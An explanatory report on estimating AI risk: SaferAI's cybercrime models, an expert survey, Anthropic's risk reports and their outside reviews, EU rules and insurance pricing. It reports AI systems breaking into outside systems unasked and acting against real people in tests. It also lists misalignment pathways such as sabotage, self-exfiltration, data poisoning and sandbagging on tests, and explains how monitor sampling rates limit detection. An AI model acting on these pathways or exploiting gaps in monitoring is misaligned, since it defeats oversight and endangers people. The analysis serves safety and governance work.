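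The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. If the humans are right, the eight models that used only simulated experts may seriously understate the effect of AI.

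SaferAI has tested parts of the method. In one experiment, the researchers secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and a specialist reviewer objected to all three changes. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer took part. In other tests, the simulated experts' estimates reflected which tasks were harder and changed sensibly with stronger attackers and defenders, but they closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. As the method paper acknowledges, two sets of estimates can agree and both be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

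### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

A Delphi study covers more risks in less detail. Experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025.

For each risk over the next five years, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses and a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and one in which they take pragmatic measures to reduce the risks.

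Under business as usual, the five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive races a 16.6% chance. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

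With pragmatic measures, five of the 24 risks still had a chance above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None had a chance below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the actual risks are not independent, and some overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The averages imply at least a 21.5% chance of some catastrophe, but we cannot tell from them how much higher the figure should be.

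The definition of a catastrophe also affects the results. Treating a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally severe values each death at $100,000. The SaferAI cyber study cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert thinking mainly about money could expect a catastrophe without expecting mass deaths.

The experts disagreed far more than the published intervals might suggest. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual opinions vary much more widely. If only 50 experts rated this risk, the usual formula implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the average itself. If more experts rated it, the standard deviation would be even larger. Three rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings about a question but cannot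 make up for missing evidence.

The survey is more useful than SaferAI's method for deciding which kinds of risk deserve attention. It covers unemployment, for instance, which SaferAI does not claim its method can handle. But the survey does not break a catastrophe into steps, so someone who doubts the 21.5% figure has no particular assumption to dispute, and a company choosing between two defences would learn little from the survey.

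### Objections to the cyber estimates

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to real attacks. The study uses Cybench to estimate AI's effect on ransom negotiations, partly because the benchmark includes cryptography, but describes the fit as poor. Some experts in the workshop pointed out that an AI can be excellent at coding without being better at persuading people. Others stressed obstacles that AI would not remove. For example, one ransomware organisation asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang without a reputation may struggle to make a credible threat.

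SaferAI treats a benchmark task as a description of a level of ability and relies on experts to estimate how that ability would affect crime. This is reasonable, but it makes the results depend mostly on the judgment of experts, who seldom find out whether they were right. Some of the AI systems whose effects they were estimating did not exist yet.

A few of the experts' answers suggest that they found the task difficult. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The average correlation was 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts.

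Another objection is that the parameters may be linked. The method handles some of these links well. Experts estimate each stage assuming the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. But the method does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, even though an easier crime should attract more criminals.

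If each pair of parameters in the invoice example had a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 90% range would widen to between £25,000 and £26 million, and the mean loss would rise from £1.95 million to £7.4 million. Ignoring positive correlations therefore understates the average loss as well as the worst cases.

The models also handle extreme losses poorly, because experts give a range for the average damage and may not allow enough for one ruinous attack. Both papers recommend modelling such events separately. But the estimates could also be too high, because the models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

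The best argument for explicit numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reliable yearly figures show no rise, something in the model needs correcting. Publishing the assumptions also lets outsiders find mistakes before any attack happens. For example, the ransomware estimate changes by a factor of nearly four depending on whether an "affiliate" is a person or a gang, an uncertainty that a colour on a risk matrix would have hidden.

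This reply is a better reason to publish the numbers than to act on them. US aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers have set few comparable limits, and current estimates are too imprecise to show whether an AI model meets one. If a government decided to tolerate $100 million a year in AI-assisted ransomware losses, that limit would fall inside SaferAI's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, and so would almost any other limit it might consider. Risk models are more useful for comparing defences and deciding which parameter to study next.

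### Events that are missing from the list

A simulation covers only the scenarios someone has put into it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of advanced AI are immature and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. SaferAI's selection also favours attacks that are already common. The method paper defends this by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

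The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests are a useful check on that argument. In all nine SaferAI risk models, the attackers are human criminals or states. The papers appeared in December 2025. In the earliest known break-in, a month later, the attacker was an AI model that nobody had told to attack outside systems. The harm was small compared with ordinary cybercrime, so SaferAI's argument may still be right about the total, but no change to the risk models' parameters would have accounted for this event.

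*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Analysts who rely on past events consider only the last group. Under the proposal, one team would regularly write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The two teams would then repeat the process, each learning from the other's work.

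This approach is based on an exercise the US government already requires of insurers that cover terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario also specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers have to estimate how much they would lose from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, even though no such attack has ever happened.

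The underlying arithmetic is simple. If *N* catastrophes happen in a period and the losses from them are *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*

In the basic version, where the number of events is independent of their size, the average total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. But nobody can estimate *Z* without some idea of what the event would look like, and insurers have few past AI losses to learn from.

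Detailed stories help because they show what the event would damage and what might limit the harm. They can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a frightening idea may look much less likely once someone has to explain every step. But the chance of a bomb at one particular corner at one particular hour is practically zero, so underwriters must estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. Two underwriters could define that class very differently and reach very different figures from the same story.

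Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent, which should make a writer's enthusiasm for a scenario less likely to raise its estimated probability. The team will still miss some catastrophes, and it can't count how many, no matter how many scenarios it writes.

### The estimates and the attacks of autumn 2026

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold or more, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

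The closest comparison in SaferAI's work is the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies. Without AI, the model gives 128 a year worldwide (10 × 200 × 0.064). Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way gives about 280 with the AI of October 2025, roughly twice as many, and about 620 with an AI that masters both benchmarks, roughly five times as many. The second estimate is probably the better comparison, because AI systems became much better at hacking during the year. An eightfold rise is larger than either, so it fits better with the human experts, who expected more uplift than the simulated ones.

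The comparison is loose because the Japanese figure covers every kind of unauthorised access in one country, while the model covers one narrow kind of attack worldwide. Notices also arrive late, and a flaw in one widely used product can produce hundreds of them at once.

Even a perfect count of breaches wouldn't test most of the formula. Breaches could rise eightfold because criminals made eight times as many attempts, because each attempt was eight times as likely to succeed, or because of some combination of the two. Telling these apart requires data on failed attempts, which victims often don't notice and criminals don't publish. A count of breaches also doesn't measure the damage each one caused.

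Evidence about how the attacks worked may be more useful. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The centre found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The lack of novelty supports SaferAI's decision to concentrate on familiar kinds of attack. The centre's findings fit less well with the study's result that attempts per attacker were not the largest cause of increased risk in any of the nine models. The simulated experts may have overestimated how much fear of detection would hold criminals back.

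None of these reports can show how many attacks would have happened without AI. According to the method paper, AI ability and attack trends are changing together, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any one level of ability. Criminals may also be using freely available models that are less capable than the best commercial ones, so analysts would need to track both. Security companies that see large numbers of attacks could look for changes in the attack stages where the risk models predict the most uplift from AI.

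A controlled trial would be a cleaner test. Researchers could publish SaferAI's predictions in advance, give some security professionals an AI and others only ordinary tools, and ask both groups to break into the same practice networks. If the group with AI got into 90% of the networks when SaferAI had predicted 77%, the researchers would know which estimate to change. The trial could measure the chance of success at each stage, but not how many criminals will decide to attack.

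## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports and their outside review

Cyberattacks are only one of the risks a developer has to judge. Anthropic runs many models, some of them only inside the company, and each could contribute to several kinds of disaster. Since February 2026 it has assessed them together in a risk report, which describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the company does to prevent this, and how much risk the company thinks remains. The 186-page August 2026 edition states its main conclusions in phrases such as "low" and "very low".

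### From capability thresholds to risk reports

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. It centered on an if-then commitment. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, ASL-3 included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined.

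Anthropic (2026) explained why it was changing this scheme when it released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

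Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Several companies adopted similar policies, but government action was slow. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

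The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a risk report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals, on which the company will grade itself. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in use.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepting significant responsibility for the change and arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The post also concedes that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

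*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a middle position. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't honour, and it values the extra transparency. But it points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

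Under the old policy, outsiders could check whether the promised safeguards were in place once a model had crossed a threshold. This check was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic also decided whether the model had crossed. Still, a company has to explain why a safeguard it promised is missing, whereas if it promises only an overall judgement, it only has to explain that judgement. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

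The policy still includes thresholds, and Anthropic has reworded those for automated research and new biological weapons since February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

### The argument in the pilot and in February

The reports are related to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide the conclusion into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so a critic can dispute a specific claim. Engineers use safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

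Anthropic first tried this with a pilot report on misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The pilot (Anthropic, 2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards in place that summer. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

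Researchers usually look for reassurance that a model can't cause the harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that safeguards would stop it. Bowman found that these three categories did not suit current models well. The models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so the limits on their abilities were not reassuring enough.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied a similar argument to Claude Opus 4.6. It began with eight ways a model might cause harm. The model might deliberately do poor safety research, sabotage particular projects, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running secretly inside the company. It might also sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

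Anthropic then argued that earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its pre-release audit had found none. It added that the model could not have defeated the audit, because it was poor at reasoning without writing down its thoughts and unreliable on long, complex tasks. Finally, the company described its monitoring and security, assessed each pathway, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

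| Step | What Anthropic could measure | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Nothing directly | Whether the eight cover the serious possibilities |
| Tendency to cause harm | Behaviour in audits and in everyday work | Whether good behaviour there means that the model has no dangerous goals |
| Ability to deceive auditors | Scores on tests of sabotage and hidden reasoning | Whether the model did its best on the tests |
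| Safeguards | How much activity the monitors cover and what they catch in trials | Whether they would stop a determined attempt |
| Conclusion | Nothing directly | How the steps combine, and what counts as "very low" |

A better test can strengthen the middle three steps, but no test can show that the list of pathways is complete.

### The August argument as a sum

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made the argument more formal. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2.

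*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the parts fit together. Anthropic sorts misalignment that arises naturally, and that could cause harm through one of the eight pathways, into three types. Known misalignment is what the company has already seen or has reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones, like the planted triggers that auditors search for. The risk is then

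*R* = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

where, for each type, *p* is the probability that it exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic describes most of these quantities in words. The percentages in the next table are invented to illustrate the calculation. For simplicity, harm here means the chance that the misalignment would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it.

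| Type | Probability that it exists | Harm | Share not prevented | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (100%) | Low (0.1%) | Low (10%) | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (1%) | No rating (20%) | Somewhat low (50%) | 0.10% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated jointly with harm as low (10%) | Rated jointly as low (2%) | Low (10%) | 0.02% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.13%** |

Most of the risk here comes from pervasive misalignment, which is the type least likely to exist and the type Anthropic is least confident of stopping. thezvi doubts that Anthropic should be even "somewhat" confident, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped the company's checks.

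The most important claim, which is not included in the sum, is one Anthropic argues for separately: that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several of the other ratings depend on this claim, because in them Anthropic treats the absence of any sign of serious misalignment as evidence that there is none. The support for the claim comes from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. But a model that recognised a test might hide its ability, which Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations.

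If the claim is false, the probabilities of the two unknown types in the invented example might rise to 5% and 30%, and the shares not prevented to 50%, 90% and 50%. The total risk would then be 1.25%, almost ten times the original figure. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, the average risk is 0.24%, nearly double the original figure. A single doubtful assumption can therefore change the estimate more than the distinctions between types of misalignment do.

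The claim about safeguards also depends on several steps. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, that some of these would happen where the company is looking, that monitors would notice at least one, and that staff would then stop it. The August report gives sampling rates that help test the second step. One monitor checked 25% of potentially harmful actions in the most common coding tools, which would give it about a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten attempts there. For some other traffic the rate was 0.2%, so the chance of sampling at least one attempt would be only 18% even if there were 100. The argument is much stronger for the coding tools, and it assumes that the model doesn't know which traffic is checked more often.

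Anthropic also relies almost entirely on judgement when it argues that the eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds both arguments unsatisfying, and summarises the first as the company having tried its best to think of pathways. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that ruling out eight dangers one has prepared for provides little evidence about a danger nobody expected. It would provide more if someone else had chosen the eight after Anthropic had designed its safeguards.

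The scope also changed between the two editions, so their ratings do not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's February description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version, according to thezvi, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In an April update, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", after observing models that were willing to misbehave in order to finish difficult tasks. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low".

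The main reason for the higher rating was the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It published its own assessment of them ten weeks later, on 23 October. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

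This can be a sound reason. In the invented example, a 10% doubt about covert capabilities nearly doubled the average risk, although the most likely value stayed at 0.13%. But readers can't tell from a single word whether Anthropic's best guess has gone up or only its uncertainty. thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium", and also points out that the total could never have been "very low", because it includes the risk from deliberately caused misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low".

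| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic's own usage in February was loose. Its summary table rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the section on that subject called it "low for the time being", and the summary ended by saying that all four risks were "low". The security blogger treats August's "low" for automated research as no change. On its website, Anthropic describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but no published probability stands behind the misalignment rating.

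In the February report, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This figure is relative, so if the likelihood were 2%, such sabotage could raise it to 3% or more. To calculate the risk, a reader would also need the actual starting likelihood and the probability of the sabotage.

Anthropic went further for new biological weapons, estimating the probability of each step. According to thezvi's account of the August figures, each group able to attempt such a weapon has a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to ten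 such groups.

The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, and a risk described as "low" can still carry a large expected harm. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a new weapon to be at least ten times as destructive. A 1 in 50 chance per decade is about 0.2% a year. At ten times the damage, the expected harm would be twice that in Anthropic's COVID-19 example. thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, and argues that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides.

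The rating for known kinds of weapon shows how a missing fact can undermine a conclusion. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, a failure The Next Web described. Anthropic had judged its safeguards in February without knowing about this large gap. When it searched the surviving records, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

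### METR's review of a survey of 16 people

Automated research is a threat because AI could advance science and technology, especially AI itself, faster than people can control. In February Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer measure its limits, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

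METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would have given that answer whether they each thought the chance was 1% or 40%, and a 40% chance is not a very low risk.

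Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

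The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. The introduction said the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had found in its own experiments that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, so better answers to the survey would not have resolved it. Anthropic had argued that a model posed little risk if it could not fully automate research. METR objected that progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if humans still chose the direction. It therefore marked its agreement with this step of Anthropic's argument as "uncertain".

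METR accepted the final rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. This evidence reasonably supports a review written in April, but it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model, because much of it came after the release.

Anthropic's response led METR to write a second version of its review. METR expected the company to state that one person had not directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it removed those two criticisms and kept the rest. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%", and measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research.

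By August Anthropic had a new test in which models try to find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, but that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. The test also measures how close a model is to replacing researchers, not how much it already speeds them up.

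In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic thought the acceleration was real but had not reached that level.

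The disagreement matters because Anthropic had planned to finish several projects by the time its models reached this threshold, including comprehensive logs of its AI development and ambitious research on security. thezvi judges that the company is not close to completing them all. Anthropic introduced Version 3.0 partly because nobody could say whether models had crossed certain thresholds, and within nine months the company and its reviewer had the same problem again.

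### How independent the reviewers were

METR's reviews had different terms. For the February report, METR saw some non-public material, but Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic could also veto the review of the August misalignment argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. It states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had.

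A veto over publication matters even when nobody uses it, because readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a harsher one would have been published. However, METR had permission to say publicly that it was working on the February review, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Deeper access also seems to have been useful, since METR could hardly have judged the pace of research inside the company from public documents.

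Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. thezvi reports that it had not requested one for the August report. The report does include Claude's review of the misalignment argument, which raised a relevant concern about training a model to do well on the measures used to assess it. But if Anthropic's models share a blind spot, a review by one of them is unlikely to reveal it.

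### Risk tolerance at other companies

Other developers have also published safety frameworks, but few give a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack estimates, found this to be one of the most widespread gaps when it assessed twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

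Some frameworks contain numbers that don't set a risk tolerance, though they may look as if they do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no acceptable probability for it. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in a test. This limits how often a safeguard fails, but the resulting harm depends on how many people make such requests and what they do with the answers. A criminal who tried 50 differently worded requests, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, would get at least one answer 92% of the time.

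A full tolerance would combine likelihood and severity, for example by accepting no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Companies have understandable reasons not to publish one, since nobody can yet show that a model meets such a limit, and a company that named a figure would have to defend accepting any deaths at all. But accepting a "low" risk also means accepting some chance of deaths, and the public can't tell how large that chance is.

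### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, some of these judgements now have legal consequences. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show that they meet the same duties by other means.

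A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must write a framework for managing these risks and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it estimates how likely and severe the harm is and compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance.

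The criteria must include measurable risk levels, defined at least partly by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This revives part of the if-then idea, since the company has to say beforehand how much risk would be too much. But the Code sets no common limit, and it allows estimates in words such as "moderate" as well as in numbers. Two companies could therefore accept very different levels of risk from similar models and both follow the Code.

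Its rules on serious incidents are more exact. The deadline for a first report to the authorities depends on the harm.

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

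The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it.

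Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a regulator would not check its risk reports first but could still compare them with those documents. If a company told the Commission that a risk was acceptable while its own risk report described growing uncertainty, officials could ask what result would have made the risk unacceptable.

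The incident deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that searches its records carefully will have more to report, and sooner, than one that rarely looks. A regulator can't easily fix this weakness. Even if the January 2026 break-in counted as a serious breach, the five-day deadline would have started only in August, when Anthropic found it.

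## Insurers that exclude or price AI risk

Insurers have to put a price on risks that a developer can simply describe as "low". An insurer that charges too little loses money and may be unable to pay claims, so it has a strong reason to find out how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost. In 2025 and 2026, many large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from their standard policies. A few specialist insurers began selling cover for it, mostly with low limits.

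### How an insurer sets a premium

The basic calculation is

*premium = claims per policy × average claim + costs + margin for uncertainty*

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery vans, and 800 of them had claims last year, averaging £2,500. The frequency is 8%, so the expected loss is £200 per van. The insurer adds £60 for costs and profit and £20 in case next year is worse, so it charges £280. With 800 claims, the sampling error is only about 7% of the frequency, and next year's vans and drivers will be much like last year's.

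If an insurer covers 100 firms that use chatbots and two make a claim, the observed frequency is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A premium based on the top of that range would be about 30 times one based on the bottom.

The average claim is even harder to estimate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer would price the Anthropic case separately because it concerned pirated books, although CSIS treats both as the same kind of failure. Separate pricing would narrow the range of losses but leave fewer cases in each group, and a rare large claim could still distort a group's average. If 999 claims cost $1,000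 each and the next costs $1.5 billion, the average jumps from $1,000 to about $1.5 million.

AI systems also change while the policy is in force. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so last year's claims come from much weaker systems.

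The customer usually knows more about its AI than the insurer does. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, warns that the riskiest firms may be the keenest to buy cover, and that firms may take less care once they have it. Suppose half the firms have an expected loss of £1,000 a year and half £5,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If it charges everyone £3,000, many of the safer firms will decide the cover isn't worth it, and the insurer will have to raise the price for the rest.

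The Geneva Association tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright. All the failures were on actuarial criteria, which cover how large and predictable losses are and what the insurer can know about them, rather than on legal or public policy criteria.

### Why 1,000 policies can behave like one

Insurance works best when claims are independent, because a bad year for one customer is then usually an ordinary year for the others. Customers that rely on the same AI model may have a bad year together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

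Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim in any year. In one case the claims are independent. In the other, every customer uses the same model, which fails once in a hundred years on average and causes a claim on every policy.

| | Independent claims | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss per year | £1 million | £1 million |
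| Chance of a year without claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Loss the insurer must survive to be safe in 99.5% of years | £1.9 million | £100 million |

The bottom row uses the 99.5% standard that EU rules apply to insurers' capital. If premiums cover the expected loss of £1 million, investors must be ready to pay another £900,000 in the independent case and £99 million in the shared case. If they want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds £72 to each premium in the independent case and £7,920 in the shared case, even though the expected loss per policy is £1,000 in both.

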